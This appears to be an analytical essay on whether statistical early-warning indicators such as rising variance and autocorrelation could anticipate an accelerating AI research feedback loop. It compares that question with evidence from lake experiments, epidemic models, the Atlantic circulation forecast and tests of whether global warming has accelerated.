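In fast forcing, conditions change too quickly for a system to keep up, although it would have been stable under each set of conditions taken separately, and its recovery rate never approaches zero. An example is a ball resting in a bowl that someone slides along a table. The ball stays near the bottom if the bowl moves slowly but rolls over the rim if it moves fast enough, even though the bowl has the same shape throughout.

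Even a gradual approach to a true threshold may give no signal, or the opposite of the expected one. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a model three-species food chain in which slightly more environmental variability wipes out the top predator. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes beforehand. In another model they review, the variance of a prey population falls as predators push it towards extinction. Remo, Fuhrmann and Jäger (2019), in *On the effect of forcing on fold bifurcations and early-warning signals*, show that outside forcing can prevent the slowing down that would otherwise appear in some models before a population collapse.

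Slowing down can also precede smooth, reversible changes, so a rising autocorrelation can be a false alarm. An observer needs independent reasons to think that a sharp threshold exists, and some idea of the mechanism, before treating the rise as a warning.

### AI benchmark series against these conditions

AI benchmark series meet almost none of the conditions, and more data would solve only part of the problem.

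The most obvious problem is the shortage of data. At 4.25 records a year, collecting a series of 60 to 100 points would take 14 to 24 years. Collecting two windows of 23 records each, enough to notice a tenfold fall in the recovery rate, would take 11 years. The records also arrive at irregular intervals, whereas the formula exp(−λΔt) assumes a fixed Δt.

Interpolation makes the series evenly spaced but adds no information. If an analyst carries each record forward until the next one, most neighbouring months have identical scores, so the autocorrelation is high however AI progress is changing. The autocorrelation would tend to fall when developers release models more often, even if research responded to disturbances in the same way as before.

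A frontier series also leaves out the downward half of the fluctuations, because a model that scores below the current best never enters it. Including every released model would restore the low scores, but most of them are low for reasons unrelated to a disturbance, such as a developer choosing to build a small, cheap model.

The most serious difficulty is that capability has no resting state. An analyst could subtract the trend line and study the gaps that remain, but it is unclear what would pull a gap back to zero. If a model scores three points above the trend because of a real discovery, later models build on that discovery and the gap stays at three points. The recovery rate is already zero, and the autocorrelation is close to 1 all along. If the three points were luck in testing, the gap disappears with the next model, which has its own luck, and the autocorrelation is always close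 to 0. Actual gaps are probably a mixture of the two, so their autocorrelation would depend mainly on the proportions of the mixture, which have little to do with any threshold.

Subtracting the trend can also produce a false early warning. Once the slope has increased, scores move steadily away from the old line, so the variance and autocorrelation of the gaps both rise. The indicators would seem to give early warning, but they would be detecting an acceleration that had already begun, which a bent-line fit is designed to detect.

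Steady noise is doubtful as well, because benchmarks enter and leave use as models improve. Each replacement is a change of measuring instrument.

A new training method is a shock from outside the benchmark trend. If the arrival of reasoning models explains part of the faster progress since 2024, the scores of earlier models did not have to change first. Information about the method, such as a research result or a developer's plans, would have been a better warning than any statistic calculated from the scores.

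A limited search of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that applies critical slowing down to AI capability scores. The closest was *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which tries to identify research topics that are about to surge. It looks for a pattern in publication counts that tends to precede a surge, defined as a peak annual paper count at least three times the 2022 count. Part of the pattern is that a keyword first reached three papers a year within the previous three years. The study presents its rule as a screening tool and does not claim to forecast.

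Two other works are less relevant to AI progress than they sound. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) proposes watching for slowing down in human skills that depend on AI. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) applies the indicators to engineered devices such as aircraft, where a controller constantly corrects small deviations and hidden damage weakens the correction. This correction acts as a restoring force, which benchmark trends seem to lack.

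### The best case: research as a feedback loop

A stronger argument for early warning starts from the feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors, rather than from benchmark scores. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the threshold that matters, at which this loop would keep progress accelerating without growth in computing power or human staff.

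Infectious diseases have a similar threshold. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R₀ is below 1, each chain of infection eventually dies out, and the disease persists only if new cases keep arriving from elsewhere. If R₀ is above 1, the disease can keep spreading without them. As R₀ rises towards 1, the chains get longer, so a chance cluster of cases takes longer to fade.

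O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, derived the indicators for standard epidemic models. For the simplest model, they got the same formulas as above, an autocorrelation of exp(−|λ|τ) at a time lag of τ and a variance inversely proportional to |λ|. They then simulated diseases crossing the threshold in both directions, 500 times each. The indicators predicted elimination well, but the approach to emergence was much harder to detect. Emergence is the relevant case for AI, where the worry is a feedback loop that strengthens toward the threshold from below.

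Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, explain the difficulty. Before a disease emerges, few people are infected, so chance events dominate and the usual approximation with normally distributed noise fails. They use a model that tracks individual cases instead. If cases arrive from outside at a rate ζ and people recover at a rate γ, the average number infected, m, follows

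dm/dt = ζ − γ(1 − R₀)m.

The whole system therefore recovers at a rate of γ(1 − R₀), which reaches zero at R₀ = 1, and the average settles at (ζ/γ)/(1 − R₀). *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) gives the variance in this model as (ζ/γ)/(1 − R₀)². The table assumes one imported case a week and infections that last a week on average.

| R₀ | Average number infected | Standard deviation | Autocorrelation between weeks |
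|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 0.95 |

In the AI version of this model, progress due to human effort and growing compute replaces imported cases, and q replaces R₀. Here q is the share of any extra progress that the loop reproduces in the next generation of models. The effects of a disturbance, such as an unexpectedly good model, would fade more slowly as q neared 1. After five generations, 3% of the extra pace would remain at q = 0.5, compared with 59% at q = 0.9.

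But the average pace also rises with q. If human effort and compute alone gave 10 index points a year, the pace would be 20 points a year at q = 0.5 and 100 at q = 0.9. At q = 0.5, the trend's slope would already have doubled, while disturbances would still fade by half in every generation. So even if the analogy holds, the indicators would not give warning before an acceleration. They could at most show that an acceleration already under way was approaching the point where it would sustain itself.

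Even then, the variance would probably not help. The standard deviation in the table grows in proportion to the average, so the spread would hardly change on the logarithmic scale that analysts normally use for AI capability. That would leave autocorrelation as the main indicator.

### The data it would need

Brett and colleagues simulated weekly case counts while R₀ rose steadily from 0 to 2. When the rise took 20 years, the threshold came after about 520 weekly counts, and most indicators responded clearly. When it took 10 years, a chance drop in infections just before the threshold disrupted most of the indicators. Even with weekly data, a single reading gave only a rough estimate of R₀. For example, a variance of 40 was compatible with any R₀ between about 0.8 and 1.1.

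A comparable AI series would have to come from inside a developer. It might record weekly research output alongside the computing power and staff used to produce it, so that an analyst could separate the loop from its outside inputs. No standard measure of that output exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and do not clearly understand what data would measure the loop.

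Brett and colleagues also tested an alternative that makes fuller use of the data, comparing how well the counts are explained by a model with constant R₀ and one in which R₀ rises steadily. Using 312 weeks of data from one simulated epidemic, the method put the threshold at 10.5 years, close to the true 10. It did better than the indicators when a disease emerged quickly and worse when it emerged slowly. That would favour the model comparison for a fast-moving field like AI, but in the simulated example the method was given the correct rates of recovery and importation, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI.

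### Where the epidemic analogy breaks

An infected person recovers and stops infecting others, but a better training method doesn't wear off. Economic models of research get their restoring force from somewhere else: new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common version,

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the capability or efficiency of AI systems. The exponent r combines the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of new ideas. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is above 1, A heads for infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects some limit to intervene first.

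Ord's equation keeps computing power fixed. Suppose instead that the research effort it supports grows at a steady rate n, which multiplies the right-hand side by exp(nt). The relative growth rate of A, written g, then obeys

dg/dt = g·(n − (1 − r)g).

When r is below 1, g settles at n/(1 − r), and small departures from that value fade at the rate n, whatever r is. With n at 0.5 a year, raising r from 0 to 0.5 doubles the steady growth rate from 0.5 to 1, and raising r to 0.75 doubles it again to 2. In all three cases, half of a small departure is gone after about 17 months. In this model, a strengthening loop speeds up progress without causing critical slowing down, so the speedup can be detected only from the trend itself.

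The length of a generation may change too. An infection lasts about as long late in an outbreak as early on, but AI could shorten the time between one generation of AI systems and the next. Ord argues that this generation time is pivotal, since growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if generation time approaches zero. Shorter generations can hide slower recovery near a threshold. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a disturbance takes three generations to halve instead of one. But if generations meanwhile shrink from 12 months to 3, the disturbance halves in about 9 months instead of 12, so recovery speeds up in calendar time even as the threshold gets closer.

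The approach to the threshold may also be fast. Each new model can change how much of the research AI does, so q could rise from well below 1 to above it within one or two releases. The theory predicts no warning under such fast forcing.

One lesson from epidemics does seem to apply to AI. A disease can pass R₀ = 1 well before it causes an outbreak, because the first chains of infection may die out by chance. In *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) conclude that a disease may be above its threshold even if repeated introductions have not caused an outbreak. Models take months to train and release, so an AI research loop could become self-sustaining while public benchmark scores still followed their old trend.

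## How early-warning indicators have performed in lakes, long ecological records and the Atlantic circulation

AI benchmark series lack most of the properties that early-warning indicators need. Lakes can have these properties, and ecologists can push a whole lake towards a threshold to test whether the indicators change before the lake crosses it. The indicators did well in those experiments, but only about as well as chance in decades of ordinary monitoring records.

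### Adding predators to a lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan are separated by an earthen dike. In early 2008 Peter was full of small plankton-eating fish and had only about 39 largemouth bass, which prey on them. Paul had at least 200 adult bass. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added 42 adult bass to Peter in three batches between July 2008 and July 2009, and left Paul alone as a reference.

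The researchers expected the bass to eat the small fish or drive them into hiding, which would let larger water fleas multiply and graze down the algae in bursts. The bass also bred, adding about 1,300 young by late August 2009. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

To track the algae, the team measured their green pigment, chlorophyll, in daily water samples and with a floating sensor that took a reading every five minutes. They calculated the main indicators from only the previous 28 days of daily samples, so a lake manager could have calculated the same figures at the time. They estimated the recovery rate by regressing each day's chlorophyll on the previous day's. A slope near 1 means that a disturbance hardly fades from one day to the next.

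In Peter Lake, the autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. The variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above Paul Lake's. In each of the three years before the experiment, Peter's chlorophyll had varied less than Paul's, relative to each lake's average, so the higher variance was not a long-standing difference between the lakes.

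The warning came more than a year before the food web finished changing, but almost a year after researchers added the first bass. Carpenter and colleagues describe the signals as visible while a transition was under way. The experiment shows that the indicators can detect a change well before it is complete, which is a weaker result than detecting it before it starts.

The 28-day window was a compromise. The team tried windows of 14 to 42 days, and the results were similar above 21 days but noisy below about 20. Under the earlier formula for the error in an autocorrelation, 28 points give a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is 0.5, so a manager who saw 0.7 in one window could not be confident that anything had changed. The persistence of the signal and the contrast with Paul were more convincing than any single reading.

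Carpenter and colleagues designed the experiment to give the indicators the best chance of working. They changed the fish community slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, and took the same measurements in another lake with the same weather. They warn that the signals may fail when a system crosses its threshold too fast or when measurement errors are large.

### Stopping a bloom

In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) gradually fertilised a lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, the often toxic organisms also called blue-green algae. They stopped adding nutrients when the early-warning indicators exceeded boundaries they had set in advance. For comparison, they monitored an unfertilised lake and a third lake that they fertilised throughout.

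Algal growth soon fell, and conditions became similar to those in the unfertilised lake. The continuously fertilised lake developed a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

The third lake was essential to the experiment. If someone acts on an alarm and nothing bad follows, it is impossible to tell from that lake's record alone whether the action worked or the alarm was false. The bloom in the continuously fertilised lake suggests that the danger was real, but this is only one comparison, and the lakes may respond differently to the same nutrients.

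A larger set of experiments produced more variable warnings. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* reports six seasons of fertilisation, five of which ended in a bloom. At least one indicator rose before every bloom, but the warning time ranged from 1 to 57 days. Cutting off a source of nutrients is possible within 57 days but almost certainly not within one.

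The researchers decided when to raise the alarm by applying quickest detection, a sequential change-point method, to the indicators, comparing each fertilised lake with a reference lake. An early-warning statistic can therefore be used as the input to a change-point detector like CUSUM.

Requiring at least one indicator to rise is a lenient test, however, because the team tracked two statistics for several variables. If six independent indicators each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a season, a healthy lake would have a 26% chance of at least one. Only one season in the experiments ended without a bloom, so they provide little evidence about how often such false alarms occur.

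Analysts also have to choose a sampling interval. *Time scale of resilience loss* examined a lake where researchers had stopped adding fertiliser because autocorrelation was rising. Autocorrelation behaved similarly across a range of time scales, both in the lake and in a simulation, so the lake's warning was probably not an artefact of one sampling interval.

### Whether the warning leaves time to act

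Pace and colleagues could stop the supply of nutrients immediately, which most lake managers cannot do. In 2009 Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a simulated fishery to study how much the speed of the response matters. In their model, large predatory fish limit the numbers of a smaller species, but the smaller species eats the predators' young. The lake can settle with either species dominant.

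Angling or building along the shore could tip the model lake towards the smaller fish. Managers can restrict angling quickly, but shoreline building removes the fallen trees where young predators hide, which takes decades to reverse. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that cutting the catch could still prevent a permanent change ten years into a shift caused by angling, whereas restoration had to start at least 45 years before a shift caused by shoreline building.

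Large rises in the indicators appeared only once the shift had started. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) explains that such late warnings are useful only if managers can change the cause quickly and do so as soon as the indicators rise. For shoreline building, even a reliable alarm would come about 45 years too late. The summary recommends finding critical levels at which to act, instead of waiting for a detectable change in an indicator.

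Contamin and Ellison (2009) used a different model, of a lake overloaded with nutrients, and found that an indicator must give at least 20 years' warning even when managers can act quickly and intensively. This result differs from the angling one partly because of inertia, meaning how slowly a system responds after managers change their approach.

### Hit rates in long records

The lake experiments covered a handful of cases, and in each one researchers deliberately disturbed the lake. Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) ran a broader test in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?* They assembled 126 records, averaging 39 years in length, of 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea.

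They fitted a smooth curve to each record and marked a turning point wherever the trend switched between rising, falling and level. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window covering a quarter of the record and looked for significant increases. An increase within the ten years before a turning point counted as a correct warning. They set aside events too close to either end of a record to classify.

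| Burthe and colleagues' counts | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point with a warning | 16 | 19 |
| Turning point without a warning | 64 | 61 |
| Warning without a turning point | 90 | 72 |
| Share of turning points with a warning | 20% | 24% |
| Share of warnings followed by a turning point | 15% | 21% |

The last two rows are calculated from the counts. The figures of 9% and 13% for correct warnings in the paper's summary are shares of all cases, including false alarms, so they are not hit rates.

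Warnings were also common at other times, so a 20% hit rate doesn't show that the indicators were useful. The variance indicator changed 161 times in 4,926 years of records, about once every 31 years. If those changes had fallen at random, about 28% of ten-year periods would have contained at least one. For autocorrelation, the figure is 24%. The comparison is rough because the changes were concentrated in some of the records, but it gives no sign that the indicators did better than chance.

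Burthe and colleagues' own test gave a similar result. They moved the turning points to random dates 1,000 times and checked whether the real turning points followed the warnings more consistently than the random ones did. Two of the 35 records with turning points passed, and one or two would be expected to pass by chance at the usual 5% level.

The test could make the indicators look worse than they are, because a switch from rising to level is much milder than the collapse of a lake's plant life, and the theory of critical slowing down does not predict a warning before every such switch. Burthe and colleagues reply that warnings also appear in models before smooth transitions, but they recommend testing systems with well-documented shifts.

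Studies of well-documented shifts have found mixed signals. In *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, Lindegren and colleagues (2012) examined two kinds of tiny crustacean before the Baltic Sea's abrupt change in 1988. The variance for one rose two years before the shift but stayed within its historical range, while the variance for the other left its own historical range only after the shift. The autocorrelation fell, although the theory predicts that it should rise.

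Sediment cores extend such records by centuries. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe one from a lake whose chemistry flickered between clear and murky conditions for years before it turned murky for good. In Foy Lake, Montana, algal remains record an abrupt change about 1,300 years ago. Spanbauer and colleagues (2014) report in *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* that a few species varied more beforehand, but most showed no warning signs. Nobody could have known in advance which species to watch.

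Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four indicators on five freshwater systems whose sudden changes ecologists already understood. They found warnings in most of the systems, but the four indicators seldom agreed. When Resource (2017), a Dutch university magazine, asked Marten Scheffer about the result, he said that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part. His group had stopped using the term "early-warning signals" and now spoke of "indicators of resilience". A measure of resilience is much less useful than a warning to anyone who needs a date, since a lake can remain fragile for years without collapsing.

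O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from lakes around the world. They first classified the kind of change in each lake and found few critical transitions. Most indicators did no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the data were processed. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one. The scarcity of critical transitions is perhaps the more important finding, because it means better statistics alone would not fix the method.

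### The prosecutor's fallacy

Much of the early evidence for the indicators came from systems chosen because they had collapsed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings criticised this practice in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). A prosecutor commits this fallacy by showing that the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent, then treating this as proof that the defendant is unlikely to be innocent.

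Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lakes are about to collapse. An indicator rises in 8 of those 10 and in 198 (20%) of the 990 healthy lakes. A study of only the lakes that collapsed would find that the indicator worked 80% of the time. But only 8 of the 206 lakes where it rose were about to collapse, so when it rises in a lake whose future is unknown, the chance of collapse is about 4%.

Boettiger and Hastings found that analysing only systems known to have collapsed also biases the indicators towards false warnings. They simulated systems whose stability never changed and analysed only those that collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose in these systems more often than they should have, because a population usually reaches the threshold by chance through a run of downward moves, which raises both. Experiments with replicates avoid this bias because the researcher chooses the lakes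 before anyone knows the outcome.

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show how to estimate an indicator's error rates for a single record. The analyst fits two models to the record, one with constant stability and one with declining stability, then generates many artificial series from each and calculates the indicator for every series. If the indicator values from the two models overlap heavily, no alarm level can catch most declines without many false alarms.

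They found that error rates could be high even under favourable assumptions. Comparing how well the two models fit the data worked better than tracking variance or autocorrelation, much as it did for fast-emerging diseases in Brett and colleagues' simulations. But this comparison requires a reasonable model of how the system loses stability.

The same selection error is easy to make with AI capability data. The ECI has one widely discussed acceleration, in 2024, and an analyst who tries enough statistics will find one that rose beforehand, in 2023. To tell whether that statistic predicts accelerations, the analyst would also need to know how often it rises when none follows, but a few years of frontier records include very few periods that weren't followed by an acceleration.

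### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

The most prominent recent forecast from early-warning indicators is about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC. This system of currents carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Many climate models suggest that enough fresh water from rain and melting ice could severely weaken it or shut it down.

Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so they instead used the surface temperature of a patch of the North Atlantic since 1870, corrected for global warming.

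They assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold, the kind of threshold described earlier, and that conditions have worsened at a steady rate since the 1920s. Near a fold, the recovery rate λ equals 2√r, so if r falls in a straight line, λ² does too. The analyst can estimate λ² from the variance and autocorrelation and extend the line to zero.

The estimated date is very sensitive to errors in λ. Suppose the recovery rate starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 over 50 years. Its square falls from 1 to 0.64 and, at that pace, reaches zero 89 years later. If the rate has really fallen only to 0.9, its square is 0.81 and the threshold is 213 years away, more than a century later than the first estimate. The published interval accounts for this statistical error, but not for uncertainty about the fold, the steady worsening or the temperature record.

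Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues challenged those assumptions in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They argue that nobody knows whether past trends in stability will continue, and that one patch of ocean may not represent the whole circulation. When they repeated the calculation with different temperature records and different indirect measures of the current, the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

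Their third objection is that the measurements have changed. Ships took few readings in the nineteenth century, and the makers of the temperature records filled the gaps by statistical methods. Better coverage can look like critical slowing down. Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and random measurement error adds 1 to the variance. The observed autocorrelation is then 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. If better measurement cuts the error variance to 0.25, the observed autocorrelation rises to 0.64, even though the ocean has not changed. The observed variance falls from 2 to 1.25 at the same time, so a disagreement between the two indicators can expose this kind of false alarm. The effects of gap-filling are less predictable.

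Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that historical data cannot show when the circulation will cross a threshold, even if it is approaching one. They do not conclude that the circulation is safe. I find no good answer to their argument in the original forecast, whose interval describes only the uncertainty within one model.

In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), René van Westen and colleagues slowly added fresh water to a detailed climate model until the Atlantic circulation collapsed. The standard statistical indicators gave different results for different stretches of the simulation. The amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic was a more dependable signal, reaching a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real circulation is moving towards that minimum,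 but the paper gives no date for a collapse.

In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under extreme climate forcings* (2025), Jonathan Baker and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that a collapse this century is unlikely. Across 34 climate models, extreme warming or added fresh water weakened the circulation but did not stop it completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The two papers differ on how close the danger is, but both rely on a mechanism that oceanographers can check against measurements.

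### Classifiers trained on simulated collapses

Machine learning can use more of the data than variance and autocorrelation do. Thomas Bury and colleagues, in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), trained a neural network on a very large number of series simulated from randomly generated equations. Some series approached one of three kinds of threshold and others approached none, and the network learned to tell these four cases apart.

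Near a threshold, very different systems behave like one of a few simple equations, so a network trained on artificial systems might recognise the same patterns in a real one. Bury and colleagues tested such a network on ecological and disease models that were not in its training data, and on real data, including sediment cores and past climate shifts. It generally separated approaching transitions from stable series better than variance or autocorrelation did, and it could also indicate what kind of transition was coming.

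These tests went beyond the training data, but the real series all ended in known transitions, and the stable series used for comparison were simulated. The tests therefore left the false-alarm rate in real, stable systems largely untested, which is the problem at issue in the prosecutor's fallacy.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a harder test, applying several methods to lake plankton records. EWSNet, a similar network trained on simulated series, performed poorly. Several of its developers took part in the study, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain the result. Plankton records are short and noisy, and many of their abrupt changes were not the kind of transition the network was trained on.

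Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict changes that the standard indicators miss. Yu Huang and colleagues, in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (2024), simulated systems that tip because conditions change too fast, and their network could predict which runs would tip. But it was trained on many simulated runs of the same system. AI development has only one history, so there is no comparable training set, and the predictions of a network trained on invented histories would depend on its designer's assumptions about accelerations.

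### What the successful cases had in common

The lake experiments succeeded with frequent measurements. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 2,016 readings a week. Carpenter acknowledges in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

The lake researchers also knew the mechanism, because they had chosen lakes where earlier experiments and models showed what adding bass or nutrients would do. They therefore knew which variables to measure and could remove the cause when the indicators gave a warning. Analysts of the long records had to look for warnings in whatever species had been counted.

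The experiment used Paul Lake as a reference. It had the same weather as Peter Lake, so researchers would not have mistaken a heatwave or storm that disturbed both lakes for a warning. Seekell (2023), who worked on the bass experiment as a doctoral student, points out that most indicators need a pristine reference system and that few such systems remain.

A reference system for AI would be even harder to find. Frontier developers buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from one another, so a new method soon reaches all of them. The only available reference is the old trend extended forward, and its slope is uncertain.

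## How climate science tests whether warming and sea-level rise have sped up

Climate scientists also have to compare a trend with its own past, because there is no second Earth to use as a reference. Global surface temperature has risen by about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s, with random swings of about 0.1°C from year to year. In that time, many people have thought that warming slowed after 1998 and that it sped up from about 2013. The slowdown was noise. The speed-up is probably real, but scientists needed more than ten years to detect it and still disagree about its size.

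### The slowdown after 1998

The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide for about a year. Temperatures then seemed to level off until about 2012. Researchers proposed many causes for this "hiatus", although nobody had shown that the underlying trend had changed.

Much of the slowdown came from measuring the trend from 1998. Suppose the underlying trend from 1998 to 2012 is 0.20°C of warming a decade. El Niño makes 1998 warmer than the trend by 0.2°C, and La Niña, its cool counterpart, makes 2011 and 2012 each cooler by 0.1°C. A straight line fitted to those 15 years has a slope of only 0.10°C a decade. If the fit starts in 1999 instead, the slope is 0.15°C a decade.

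Trends from short windows are unreliable even when nobody has cherry-picked the dates. With a scatter of 0.1°C, the slope of a 10-year window has a standard error of about 0.11°C a decade, more than half the trend itself. For a 30-year window, the standard error is about 0.02°C a decade.

*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) reviews formal tests of the hiatus. Studies that used change-point methods found no change of slope around 1998. Another study fixed 1998 in advance as the date of the change, which makes a change easier to detect, and still found no detectable difference between the trends before and after it. Warming did slow for some years, which climate scientists mostly attribute to natural swings in the Pacific, but a temporary cooling on top of a steady trend is not a change in the trend.

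The same mistake can make warming appear to accelerate. One research group compared warming of 0.18°C in 2000–2009 with 0.35°C in 2010–2019. The rate seems to have nearly doubled, but each figure has a standard error of 0.11°C, so the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

### A surge too small to detect

Beaulieu and colleagues tested for a recent surge in four records of annual global temperature, from NASA, NOAA, Berkeley Earth and the British HadCRUT project. NASA's record begins in 1880 and the others in 1850. The team fitted each record with a series of straight segments, which had to meet in some fits and could jump in others, and used BIC to choose the number of bends. Every record had a bend in the 1960s or early 1970s, when warming sped up, and none had a later one.

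The result depends on how the model treats noise. A warm year tends to follow a warm year, because the ocean responds slowly, so several hot years in a row are weaker evidence of a new trend than the same number of unrelated hot years. Beaulieu and colleagues used first-order autoregressive noise, or AR(1):

ε(t) = φ·ε(t−1) + Z(t),

where φ is the share of one year's deviation that carries over to the next and Z is fresh random noise. For estimating a long-run average, n readings with this kind of noise are worth about n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. If φ is 0.6, that is a quarter as many. When the team refitted the HadCRUT record as if every year were independent, the method reported several false changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012.

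They then looked more closely at HadCRUT from 1970 to 2023. The most likely date for a change was 2012, with a slope of 0.19°C a decade before it and 0.29°C after it. This 53% increase was only 1.5 standard errors. If they had chosen 2012 in advance, 2.0 standard errors would have been statistically significant. Because they had searched for the date, they simulated 100,000 series with no change and found that the threshold was 3.1.

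To pass the test, the warming rate would have had to rise by 107%, to 0.39°C a decade. If the date of the change had been known in advance, a rise of about 70% would have been enough. The data did not pass even with 2023 included, a year hotter than 99% of the values the old trend predicted, because one extreme year is weak evidence about the warming rate.

Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated how large a surge would have to be for later data to reveal it.

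| Start of the surge | Rise in slope needed with data to 2024 | With data to 2030 | With data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

For a surge that began in 2015, the figure with data to 2024 is 133%. Waiting for more data helps much less with a surge that began in 1990, because only the 20 years from 1970 define the old trend, and later data add no information about it.

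These percentages apply to the measured slope. A true rise of exactly that size would go undetected about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured slope as to raise it. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in 2012 with data to 2023, the true rise would have to be nearly 140%. So warming could have accelerated a lot without the change being detectable yet, as Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledged.

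### Subtracting El Niño

Some of the noise in global temperature has known causes, such as El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf estimated these effects and removed them before testing whether warming had sped up.

The researchers first fitted a smooth curve to each temperature record, so that the long-term trend would not distort their estimates of natural effects. They then regressed the monthly deviations from this curve on three separately measured quantities: the temperature of part of the tropical Pacific, volcanic haze in the atmosphere, and the number of sunspots. They included a time lag for each, because global temperature takes some months to respond. After subtracting the estimated effects, they refitted the curve to the adjusted data and repeated the procedure until the corrections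 changed by less than 0.01°C.

The adjustment shortens the wait because the uncertainty of a slope is proportional to the scatter around the line. Suppose it halves the scatter by explaining three-quarters of the variance. The 2012 change in HadCRUT would then be 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.5, just under the threshold of 3.1. With data to 2024, the smallest detectable surge starting in 2010 would fall from 84% to 42%. Without the adjustment, a 42% surge would not be detectable until the late 2030s.

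The adjustment can also remove part of an apparent surge. El Niño warmed 2024, so Foster and Rahmstorf's correction lowered that year's temperature. A hot year at the end of a record can make the latest slope much steeper, just as the heat of 1998 flattened the slope that followed.

Foster and Rahmstorf tested five records, adding the European ERA5 data to the four above. In the adjusted data, a bent line showed a change in the warming rate in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in every record, even after correcting for having searched for the date. A smooth curve showed acceleration with over 98% confidence. Neither test reached 95% confidence on the raw data, even with 2024 included, so the adjustment, not the extra year, made the surge detectable. With 2023 and 2024 left out, the adjusted NASA and NOAA records still reached 95%, but the other three did not.

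Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, objected to the noise model. They showed that some seasonal pattern remained in the monthly data, which could produce false breaks. They then repeated the analysis with a model that accounted for the seasonal pattern.

| Record | Slope before the break (adjusted, °C a decade) | Slope after | p-value, adjusted data | p-value, raw data |
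|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.000003 | 0.07 |
| NOAA | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.000004 | 0.04 |
| HadCRUT | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.29 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| ERA5 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.00008 | 0.10 |

The break still appeared with a different noise model. The five records share many of the same measurements and all contain the same El Niños, so they are not five independent confirmations. Triacca and Pasini also used Foster and Rahmstorf's adjusted data, so any error in the adjustment would also affect their test.

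That adjustment is the main point of dispute. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but notes that the statistical tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact, although the effect of El Niño is an estimate. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, made the same criticism in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* and said there was still no statistical evidence of a surge.

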